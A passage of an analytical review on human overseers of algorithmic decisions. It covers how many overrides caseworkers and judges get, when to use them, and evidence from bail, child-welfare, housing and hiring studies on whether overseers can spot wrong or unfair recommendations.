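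This conclusion doesn't follow from the result. Suppose the employment office's managers are choosing between weights of 0.25 and 0.5 on equal treatment, and the two resulting lists differ by only ten people. A caseworker with ten overrides could turn one list into the other. But doubling the weight would also have changed only ten decisions, so the result may just mean that the exact weight matters little.

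Counting decisions can't show which reading is right, because ten overrides matter far more if they all affect one small group. Showing that the overseer has power over values would require reporting how far the social statistics differ between the two sets of decisions.

The experiment could also understate what a determined overseer can do. Its simulated overseer makes the decisions that some other set of weights would produce. A real one could choose whichever five tracts would do the most damage, even if no set of weights would produce that choice.

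### Correct overrides that make outcomes less equal

In the second experiment, the simulated overseer corrected randomly chosen decisions to match the true label. On average over 1,000 runs, the social statistics got worse as the number of corrections rose. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute this to bias in the data.

This probably happens because the penalties make the algorithm accept some prediction errors in return for more equal results, so an overseer who corrects those errors makes the results less equal again. In the employment office, suppose the algorithm recommends training for 150 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men. According to past records, 120 women and 180 men should have received it. The caseworker gives training to 30 men whom the algorithm missed and withdraws it from 20 women who didn't need it. All 50 overrides match the records, and accuracy rises by 5 percentage points.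 But the training rate, which was 30% for both groups, is now 26% for women and 36% for men.

This seems to be the most useful idea in the experiments. A conscientious, competent and unprejudiced overseer can still work against the strategic decision-maker just by treating the historical record as the right answer. The caseworker and management would disagree about the hit rate, because management would count some of those 50 corrections as mistakes.

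Tschiatschek and colleagues rescaled their experiment's statistics to run from 0 to 1, so their plots show the direction of the effect but not its size in the original units. They also found that the same number of corrections could have very different effects from one run to the next, as expected from the arithmetic of group rates.

### Global and local strategies

The third experiment tested the argument about coordination. Tschiatschek and colleagues divided the tracts into two groups by the race feature and compared one global and two local strategies on the fifth of the data held out for testing. The global strategy applied the intended objective to the whole population. In one local strategy, the overseers corrected a share of decisions to match the true label. In the other, each overseer optimised the intended objective for their own group.

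The table shows their results; lower penalties are better. The last column combines the two average penalties using the intended weights of 0.5 and 0.25.

| Strategy | Race penalty | Tax penalty | Accuracy | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global objective | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 | 4.18 |
| Local corrections | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 | 4.89 |
| Local objective | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 | 3.94 |

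Overseers who optimised the objective for their own group had higher accuracy and a lower weighted penalty than the global strategy, so these numbers don't support Tschiatschek and colleagues' description of the global strategy as the best trade-off. Readers can't calculate the full value of the objective from the table, because the training procedure scored predicted probabilities rather than accuracy. But the table provides no evidence that a lack of coordination did any harm.

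The differences are also small compared with the standard errors, shown after the ± signs. The clearest difference between the global strategy and a local one is 1.34 points on the race penalty. If the estimates are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.8, so chance could explain it. Testing all strategies on the same tracts may have made the comparison more precise, but we can't calculate by how much from the separate standard errors.

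The accuracies are a more serious problem. Half of all tracts lie above the median, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The global strategy was right only 45% of the time, and no organisation would knowingly use an algorithm that does worse than guessing. The overseers' corrections raised accuracy by 10 points, which would mean changing at least a tenth of the global strategy's decisions, far more than the 1% in the first experiment.

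Poor accuracy isn't inevitable with these data. Tschiatschek and colleagues built their model with the software toolkit scikit-lego, whose guide applies a fairness constraint to the same housing data with the same median split. The guide reports much fairer predictions at only "a slight cost in accuracy". The guide used a different sensitive feature and a looser test, so the results aren't directly comparable. The penalties in the Vienna experiment may have been strong enough to overwhelm the predictions.

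The argument about coordination is arithmetic, and it still holds in the example of the two districts. The experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises or how much harm it does.

### Problems with the data

The feature labelled "proportion of blacks by town" isn't a proportion. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* gives the formula as

B = 1000(b − 0.63)²,

where b is the share of Black residents in the town. A town with no Black residents has a value of 396.9. Towns where 26% and 100% of residents are Black both have a value of 136.9. A model can therefore equalise the average of B between expensive and cheap tracts without equalising their racial make-up.

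The third experiment split the tracts at a value of 50. If this refers to B as it appears in the data, the lower group contains only towns where about 41% to 85% of residents are Black, and a town that is 90% Black would be grouped with one that has no Black residents. The lower group must also be small, because three quarters of the tracts have a value above 375, according to the summary statistics in *Solution Data Exploration*. One of the two simulated overseers therefore had far fewer tracts to work with than the other.

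The formula reflects what the economists who compiled the data in the 1970s assumed, that racial segregation raised house prices. According to Fairlearn, an open-source fairness project, other researchers found no evidence for this, and one analyst could not match all the values of B to the original census. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, decided to remove the dataset and strongly discourage its use except for teaching and studying ethical issues in data science.

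That exception arguably covers an experiment about fairness, and Tschiatschek and colleagues chose the data so that others could easily reproduce their results. They also say that the choice of model isn't important for their argument. The flaws in B matter little for illustrating that changed decisions can alter a statistic, but they matter much more for drawing conclusions about race or about how much power caseworkers have over job seekers.

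### What human overseers add

All the overseers in these experiments were simulated. They were a model with different weights, a random corrector with access to the right answers, and local optimisers with complete information about management's goals. Human overseers know less about the right answers and the goals, but they may know more about the person each decision affects.

Research on courts suggests that real overrides aren't random either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges departed from a risk-assessment tool's recommendations about 30% of the time, far above the 1% in the housing experiment. The review also reports longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that bias against an out-group may drive some of the departures. If so, these overrides would fall mainly on one group. But the review also cites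 research from 2025 in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so an average over all judges would hide differences between them.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Tschiatschek and colleagues or repeated their experiments with human participants. Later work from the same Vienna research project did involve people, but it studied how explanations help them discuss an algorithm. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices read a mock newspaper article about a labour office that plans to sort job seekers into three classes. In the article, the office agrees to a workers' union's demand that advisers be able to override the classification, but it is also developing new objectives based on the classes, which could eventually affect how it distributes money. The advisers' power to override individual classifications might then matter less than it first appears.

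Explanations are also the main practical remedy that Tschiatschek and colleagues propose. Most existing methods explain why an algorithm made a particular prediction, but the researchers argue that the strategic decision-maker also needs to know how overseers change the results. Overseers, in turn, need to know which values they are supposed to serve and how their decisions may affect society over time. The researchers suggest inferring an overseer's values from their decisions and comparing those values with the intended values.

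A method from the same workshop could help with this. In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree, a set of simple yes-or-no rules, to describe which predictions their fairness method had changed. An employment office could do the same with its caseworkers' overrides and might find, for example, that most downward overrides concern recent immigrants over 50. One caseworker's 50 overrides would probably be too few to reveal such a pattern reliably, so the office would have to combine overrides from several years or several caseworkers. Combining overrides from several caseworkers could hide the prejudice of a single one.

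## When should an overseer use a scarce override?

If all 1,000 files at the employment office arrived on the same morning, the caseworker could rank them by how much an override would help and use her 50 overrides on the top 50. When files arrive one at a time, she has to decide on each before she sees the next, and she usually can't revisit a case once the job seeker has received a letter.

Doctors with fixed budgets have the same difficulty. In *Budgets as Dynamic Gatekeepers* (1996), Pollack and Zeckhauser modelled a doctor who gets a fixed sum each year for referring patients to hospital. One patient arrives per period, and the doctor sees how much that patient would benefit before deciding whether to spend part of the budget. The model of Pokharel and colleagues has much the same structure, with overrides in place of referrals.

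### What an override gains

In each of T periods, two homeless households arrive and one place is available. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The amount each household's situation would improve if it got the place comes from the same distribution. The gain from an override, written Δ, is the better-off household's improvement minus the worse-off household's, or zero if that difference is negative. Either household is equally likely to improve more, so an override would gain nothing in half of all periods.

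Δ already subtracts what the worse-off household loses. But it gives equal weight to an improvement for either household, and a strategic decision-maker may have chosen the default because they believe need should count for more. They would think that an overseer who follows the model's advice perfectly undermines the rule very efficiently.

### One override and two periods

Suppose the overseer has one override and two periods left. If she saves the override, she will use it in the last period if it would improve the decision, because she will have no later period to save it for. Saving it is therefore worth the average gain from overriding in one period, counting the gain as zero when overriding would not help. She should override now only if the gain now is at least that large.

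For example, if improvements follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, where larger values are less likely, the gain is zero half the time and otherwise follows the same distribution. The average gain is 0.50, so this is the threshold with two periods left. The chance that a gain reaches a level t is e^(−t)/2, which is 30% for t = 0.50. In the other 70% of cases, the overseer keeps the override for the second period.

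With three periods left, a saved override is worth more, because the overseer will have two more chances to use it well. She can count on at least the 0.50 from waiting until the end, and she will sometimes do better by using it in the middle period. On average, the amount by which a gain exceeds t is also half of e to the power −t, counting gains below t as zero. Each threshold is therefore the previous one, t, plus ½e⁻ᵗ:

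0.50 + ½e^(−0.50) = 0.80

0.80 + ½e^(−0.80) = 1.03

The threshold is 0.80 with three periods left, 1.03 with four, and 1.95 with twelve, when only about 7% of cases justify an override. An overseer who follows this rule for twelve periods gains 2.02 on average from her single override, while one who overrides at the first opportunity gains 1.00. Someone who could see all twelve gains in advance would average 2.41, so the rule achieves about 84% of that.

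### The general rule

With more than one override, the value of saving one depends on how many others the overseer has. Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. Let μ be the average welfare per period under the default, and p the chance that the default is already the better choice. Then

V(τ, k) = μ + p·V(τ−1, k) + (1−p)·E[max{V(τ−1, k), Δ + V(τ−1, k−1)}],

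where E is an average over the cases in which an override would gain something. In such a case the overseer picks the better of two options. She can move on with all k overrides, or take the gain Δ and move on with k − 1. She should override if Δ is at least

V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1),

which is the difference that one more override would make to the remaining periods. To calculate every threshold, one starts from the end, where V(0, k) = 0, and works backwards. These are the first few for the exponential example:

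| Periods left | 1 override left | 2 overrides left | 3 overrides left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The threshold falls as fewer periods remain and rises as fewer overrides remain. It reaches zero once the overseer has at least as many overrides left as periods.

The employment office handles too many files for such a table, but a shortcut works well for large numbers. Suppose the caseworker can recognise all 200 wrong recommendations among the 1,000, and that correcting one gains 1 on average, with gains again exponentially distributed. If she corrects every mistake she sees, she uses up her 50 overrides on the first 250 files, by the end of March if files arrive evenly over the year. Her total gain is about 50.

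To make the overrides last, she should correct only the most valuable quarter of the mistakes, which are those with gains above 1.39. These gains average 2.39, so 50 overrides would gain a little under 119 in total. If she has 10 overrides left in July, when about 100 mistakes are still to come, she should raise the threshold to 2.30. If she has 40 left then, she should lower it to 0.92.

The impatient and patient caseworkers both have a hit rate of 100% and raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the patient one does more than twice as much good. Managers who measure only hit rates or accuracy can't see this difference.

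### The end of the budget year

Pollack and Zeckhauser were mainly interested in the waste that fixed budgets cause. Early in the year, the doctor in their model is reluctant to spend because a more deserving patient might turn up later. If none does, he spends the remaining money late in the year on patients he would have turned away earlier. They add that real officials have another reason to spend their whole budget, because a superior may conclude from unspent money that the department needs less.

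Late spending makes sense for a single overseer, because an unused override is worth nothing, but it can be wasteful across several overseers. Suppose two caseworkers each have four periods left, and one has a single override while the other has three. According to the table, the first should turn down a gain of 1.00, while the second should override for a gain of 0.10. Moving one override from the second to the first would increase their total expected gain by 0.34.

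An organisation could avoid this by letting caseworkers share a budget or carry unused overrides into the next year. But a shared budget would remove the protection that separate caps give a group concentrated in a prejudiced caseworker's district.

### Why the size of the gains doesn't matter

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best overseer doesn't override more often when more is at stake. The override rate stays exactly the same if every possible improvement becomes ten times as large, or if a fixed amount is added to every improvement. The rate depends only on the number of periods and overrides, the chance that the default is already right, and the shape of the distribution of improvements. "Shape" means everything about the distribution that stays the same when it is stretched or shifted.

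The proof works backwards from the last period. Each improvement has the form a + sX, where X is a random amount whose distribution has a fixed shape, s stretches it and a shifts it. The gain from an override is the difference between two improvements, so a cancels and the gain is s times an amount Z that depends only on that shape.

In the last period, an override is worth the average gain, which is proportional to s. Suppose that the extra welfare from holding any number of overrides is proportional to s when τ − 1 periods are left. With τ periods left, the overseer compares the value of keeping an override with the gain from using it. Both are proportional to s, so s does not affect which is larger, and the extra welfare with τ periods left is also proportional to s. By induction, this holds for any number of periods.

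The threshold is a difference between two such values, so it equals s·θ, where θ depends only on the shape, the state and p. The overseer overrides if sZ ≥ sθ, or equivalently if Z ≥ θ. Making s ten times larger multiplies both the gain from an override today and the gain from the one she would give up later by ten, so her decision stays the same.

This result depends on overrides having no drawback except using up the budget. If overrides were unlimited but each took an hour of paperwork, larger gains would justify more overrides, because the paperwork would take an hour however much was at stake. Many organisations restrict overrides through effort and approval, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Within the model, the theorem is fairly robust. Pokharel and colleagues note that the argument also works if more than two households arrive in each period, or if the overseer receives new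 overrides at random times.

### Why rare large gains call for patience

The best override rate can depend heavily on how gains are distributed across cases. In two hypothetical offices, an override gains 1 on average, so with two periods and one override, the threshold for using it on the first case is 1 in both. In the first office, half of all cases offer a gain of 2 and the rest offer nothing, so the first case has a 50% chance of justifying the override. In the second office, 2% of cases offer a gain of 38, 48% offer 0.5 and the rest offer nothing, so the chance is only 2%. The few very large gains raise the average, and so the value of waiting, above what a typical case offers.

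Pokharel and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a million cases for each of several distributions, with one override and two periods. The chance of saving the override in the first period was 0.697 for the exponential distribution, and multiplying the scale by 100 didn't change it. The chance was 0.668 for a half-normal distribution, in which very large values are less common, and 0.802 for a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution, in which they are more common. It was about 0.96 for an extremely heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, although simulated averages are unreliable when they depend so much on a few enormous values.

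The same gain can therefore justify an override in one office and not in another. Two of the simulated distributions had an average improvement of 1, but the threshold was 0.37 for the lighter-tailed one and 0.58 for the heavier-tailed one. An overseer who could gain 0.5 by overriding should do so in the first case and wait in the second.

In simulations with five overrides over 20 periods, the best overseer used most of them near the end when improvements were heavy-tailed, but used them at a nearly constant rate when improvements were half-normal. An office where a rare override prevents a disaster should therefore expect a good overseer to have many unused overrides for most of the year. It would be a mistake for a manager to conclude that she didn't need them and cut her budget.

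Pokharel and colleagues suggest that software should help overseers decide when to act, as well as flag which cases deserve attention. An employment office could display the current threshold next to each file. That would require an estimate of how gains are distributed. Few organisations have one, because they never see what would have happened without the override.

### Departures from routine in St. Louis

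To see whether people behave like this, Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness services provided in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more intensive support. They had no algorithm or formula for deciding who got which, so the researchers had to work out what a "default" would have been.

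They took it from their earlier work, *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), where they trained short decision trees, with at most four questions in a row, to predict placements from 34 facts about a household. One rule assigns transitional housing to households whose male head earns no more than $666.50 a month and either has called the city's hotline before or is under 23. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trees scored 0.87 for transitional housing and 0.76 for shelters. The researchers treated these rules as the caseworkers' routine and counted every departure from them as discretion.

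Of 12,546 placements, 3,065 differed from the predicted routine. These included 688 households that got transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter (upward overrides, in effect) and 749 that got a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing (downward overrides). A more complex model predicted the placements much better, scoring 0.95 for shelters and 0.94 for transitional housing, so many of the differences followed a pattern that the short rules did not capture.

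There is some evidence that caseworkers chose well when they moved households up from a shelter to transitional housing. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much transitional housing would reduce each household's risk of becoming homeless again. The average reduction was larger for the 688 households moved up than for random groups of the same size for which the tree had also predicted a shelter. The households moved down to a shelter gave up about as much as random groups would have. Households moved in either direction were less vulnerable than average, which fits the idea of departing from a needs-based rule when someone less needy would gain more. But these gains are predicted, not observed, and the predictions could be wrong if caseworkers acted on facts missing from the records.

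In the later study, caseworkers departed from the routine in 21.3% of placements in the two programmes. The table shows how the odds of a departure varied by situation. Each odds ratio compares two situations, and 1 means no difference. The table compares Monday and the weekend with Tuesday to Friday, and December with October, when the American government's fiscal year begins. An exit means that a household left a programme in the previous seven days, which freed a place. Asterisks mark results that would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if there were no real difference.

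| | All departures | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.244* | 1.140 | 1.241* |
| Weekend | 0.762* | 0.813 | 0.639* |
| December | 0.592* | 0.730 | 0.547* |
| Each exit from transitional housing | 0.995 | 1.021 | 0.952* |
| Each exit from a shelter | 0.995 | 0.971* | 1.026* |

If the rate from Tuesday to Friday was 21%, these ratios would imply about 25% on Mondays and 17% at weekends.

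Vacancies changed the direction of departures more than their number. When places in transitional housing had recently opened up, caseworkers moved fewer households down to a shelter and perhaps moved more up. When shelter beds had opened up, the opposite happened. The odds ratios look small because each is for a single exit. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 exits from transitional housing, was associated with 19% lower odds of a downward departure.

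The model predicts this result if a vacancy makes an override easier, but almost any other explanation would predict it too. If a caseworker sends a household to a shelter because transitional housing is full, the decision would still be recorded as a departure from the routine, even though the caseworker made no judgement about who would benefit. Pokharel and colleagues treat the result as a consistency check, which seems right.

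The calendar results are harder to interpret. The researchers say that frequent departures early in the week and the fiscal year resemble what their model predicts when very large gains are rare. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The model predicts only a slight preference for acting early. Among the simulated two-period examples, just one led to more overrides in the first period than in the second, and the chances were 34.5% and 32.8%.
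- In the model, only upward overrides use up the budget, and downward ones save it. But none of the three calendar effects in the table is statistically significant for upward departures.
- Departures didn't decline steadily. They were least common on Thursdays among the weekdays and rose again on Fridays. Compared with October, only November, December and June were significantly lower.

Staffing could also explain the weekly pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, and they may leave unusual cases until Monday. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge this, so they tested whether the link between remaining housing capacity and departures grew stronger as the fiscal year went on, which would be a sign of budgeting that staff schedules wouldn't produce. They found no evidence that it did, and conclude that they can't separate rationing from ordinary calendar effects with their data.

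The study has more basic limits as a test of how people use scarce overrides. St. Louis had no cap on departures, so the "budget" was a changing supply of housing. The caseworkers never saw a recommendation, so they can't have rejected one. Some departures are probably errors by the tree. Allowing six questions in a row instead of two lowered the measured departure rate from 23.4% to 19.7%, although the main odds ratios barely changed. In the records, discretion varied with capacity and with the calendar, but that doesn't establish that anyone was saving overrides for later.

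### When the overseer misjudges the gain

The threshold rule also assumes the overseer knows each gain exactly. A real caseworker has only an impression from an interview and a file. Pokharel and colleagues suggest the rule could still work if she applied it to the gain she should expect given that impression. How this changes her decisions depends on the kind of mistakes she makes.

Suppose that the overseer's impression of a case is accurate with probability r, and otherwise belongs to a different case, as if she had mixed up two files. In the housing model, the two households would improve equally on average, so overriding a random case has no average effect. An apparent gain of y is therefore worth r·y. Future gains shrink by the same factor, and so does the value of saving an override. By the invariance theorem, she should use the same thresholds for apparent gains as for real ones,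 and she can do so without knowing how often she is wrong.

Her overrides achieve less. If r = 0.6, one override over two exponential periods gains 0.48 on average instead of 0.80. But she uses the override equally often, so her override rate doesn't indicate how good her judgement is.

A consistent bias does change the rate. If she overestimates the benefit of every override by 0.5, she also overestimates the value of saving the override. This partly cancels the error, but she still overrides too readily. With two exponential periods, she uses the override on the first case 37% of the time instead of 30%, and gains 0.77 on average instead of 0.80.

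Mistakes matter more at the employment office, because most of its recommendations are right. Suppose that overriding a correct recommendation costs 1 on average, as much as correcting a wrong one gains. Overriding a random file then loses 0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8). If the caseworker mixes up files with probability 1 − r, an apparent gain of y is worth

r·y − 0.6(1 − r).

For r = 0.6, this is positive only if y is above 0.4, so the caseworker should ignore smaller apparent gains even on the last file of the year, when she has overrides to spare. Using up those overrides just because they are about to expire would make her decisions worse.

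The same formula gives the number of overrides she could use well. With perfect judgement, she would want to correct all 200 mistakes, so a cap of 50 is a severe restriction. With r = 0.6, about 134 files would have an apparent gain above the minimum of 0.4. With r = 0.3, the minimum rises to 1.4 and only about 49 files exceed it. A cap of 50 would then not reduce her gain on average, and her overrides would gain about 15 in total, compared with nearly 119 for a caseworker who made no mistakes.

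## Can overseers tell which recommendations are wrong?

The caseworker's 50 overrides can help only if she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Researchers struggle to measure this skill in real institutions because an override often prevents them from learning whether it was needed. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that defendant would have done while free.

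### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. It recommended detention for roughly the riskiest 16% and release for everyone else. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

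The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so there was a clear standard for evaluating their decisions. But a judge may override the algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison, however strict she is.

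Some of that safest 80% were in jail, so their behaviour if released is unknown. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because the court assigned cases almost at random among the judges working at a given time. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, so if one judge released nearly everyone below some risk score, the misconduct rate among those released approximates the rate for everyone below that score. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended a straight line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

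The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how many detained defendants one assumes would have committed misconduct if released. If that assumption can range from none of them to all of them, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random.

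The misconduct rate among the people judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If both figures are right, the people judges jailed were less of a risk than those they released. The estimate for all defendants has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance.

These results describe judges, not individual overrides, but the study's averages also imply roughly how often overrides were right. About 29% of the people whom judges released against the recommendation went on to commit misconduct, so about 71% of those overrides were right, if a release is right when the person commits no misconduct. Of the people whom judges detained against the recommendation, only about 10% would have committed misconduct, though that estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of around 7 points.

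We can't infer much about overseers' skill from the gap between 71% and 10%. Most defendants stay out of trouble when released, including most of those with high scores, so almost any release looks right and almost any detention looks wrong. A hit rate is informative only when compared with the rate that random overrides in the same direction would achieve and with the break-even rate, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

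### What the better judges did differently

After correcting for statistical noise, the researchers found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, gender, political party and a law degree didn't predict performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

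Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts the algorithm also had. The better judges outperformed this model of themselves, which suggests that the additional facts they used helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently to only the facts the algorithm had.

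The weaker judges made mistakes partly because they relied on irrelevant information. They put too much weight on details such as out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

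All the judges therefore had private information, but only a few used it well. The judges had less of it than many overseers do, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes. A caseworker who interviews a job seeker may learn more, so the 90% figure may not hold for employment offices.

### Call screeners who noticed faulty scores

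The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labelled some high-scoring calls as mandatory investigations, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval.

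A technical fault wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one correct data would have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether staff could recognise wrong scores. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

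The staff took the tool into account. After its launch, the share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that met the criteria for a mandatory investigation.

Staff still investigated most of the calls that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, and they rarely corrected overestimates below the highest scores. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data, so it shows that staff could compensate for a data fault, but not that they could predict harm better than a working model. The visits provide some independent evidence, but only about calls that staff chose to investigate, just as the data on defendants cover only those who were released.

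De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did so well. Staff could open the county's records and see a family history that the tool had read as zero, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. New employees who have always worked with the tool might be worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The Allegheny staff avoided many errors of both kinds, but participants in an online experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) did not.

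The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, estimated how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The 184 participants who could adjust the recommendations made them less accurate overall. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. They were also more confident in the final estimates than participants who couldn't adjust anything (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

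This is partly because the participants had only the same information as the model. A large error often means that a student did unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, which nobody could tell from the profile. But the lack of information doesn't explain why people would correct large errors less than small ones. Everyone judged the same 20 profiles, so a few badly wrong recommendations that happened to look plausible could have produced the pattern.

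People may also judge a case relative to the number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their minds.

Many public systems show overseers the recommendation before they make their own judgement. Prison staff in Catalonia, for example, use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgement of their own. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that somebody will reoffend are correct.

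These two figures don't establish that staff are anchored. The agreement rate covers all assessments, and if most of those are of low risk, staff could be right to agree with nearly all of them. An agency could test for anchoring by asking some staff to write down their own assessment before they see the tool's.

Checking a recommendation also takes effort, and the better the algorithm is, the less often checking finds a mistake. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can check an application or accept the AI's recommendation. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if the recommendation has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If each of 100 recommendations has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks them all. If each has a 5% chance, the recruiter checks none and makes about five mistakes. The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer,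 so the recruiter makes better decisions with the worse AI. The better AI's disadvantage disappears only when it is close to perfect.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants had taken a maths test, so there was a correct answer for each application. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it first.

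Recruiters did better with any of the AIs than with none, and best with the perfect one. But those with the 75% AI did better on average than those with the 85% AI. They also spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections. This is another way the employment office's 79% algorithm could lead to better decisions than its 80% one, even if the caseworker knows nothing that would make up for either algorithm's weaknesses.

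The experiment is weaker evidence for buying a worse algorithm than its headline result suggests. The difference between the two imperfect AIs was statistically significant only on a scale that combined recruiters' decisions with their confidence. The estimate of that difference was less precise when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. An employer worried about inattention could also try stronger incentives or more engaging tasks, both of which Dell'Acqua mentions, before giving up accuracy.

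Public scrutiny, a possible remedy for inattention, can instead push people towards the recommendation that is easiest to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

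### Unfair recommendations

An overseer may also need to notice that a recommendation is unfair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had previously done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

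A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair system this tendency disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men. They favoured Germans over Italians whichever system they used.

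Even when a system rated one applicant much higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet this weak influence reversed the direction of gender bias because it pushed decisions the same way in case after case. An office that measured only how often its staff agreed with the system might conclude that the system had little effect.

Professionals could see the bias, because the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs for being a man and two minus signs for being a woman. Most participants would also have earned more by following either system than they did from their own choices. In later interviews, professionals said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people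 who oversee AI must be able both to find unwanted behaviour and to react to it effectively, but these professionals had a financial reason not to react.

In most real systems, unfairness would be harder to spot. A caseworker reading the file of one immigrant rejected by the algorithm can't see that the algorithm recommends training for 20% of immigrants and 40% of everyone else. The file may contain a good reason for the refusal. She would need statistics on many cases to notice the gap, and statistics from her own district might not show it.

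Overseers who are good at finding inaccurate recommendations may also make fairer decisions. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared how often white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk were released. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and the judges who beat it on accuracy were more likely to beat it on fairness too, though they didn't eliminate the gap.

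### Whether explanations help

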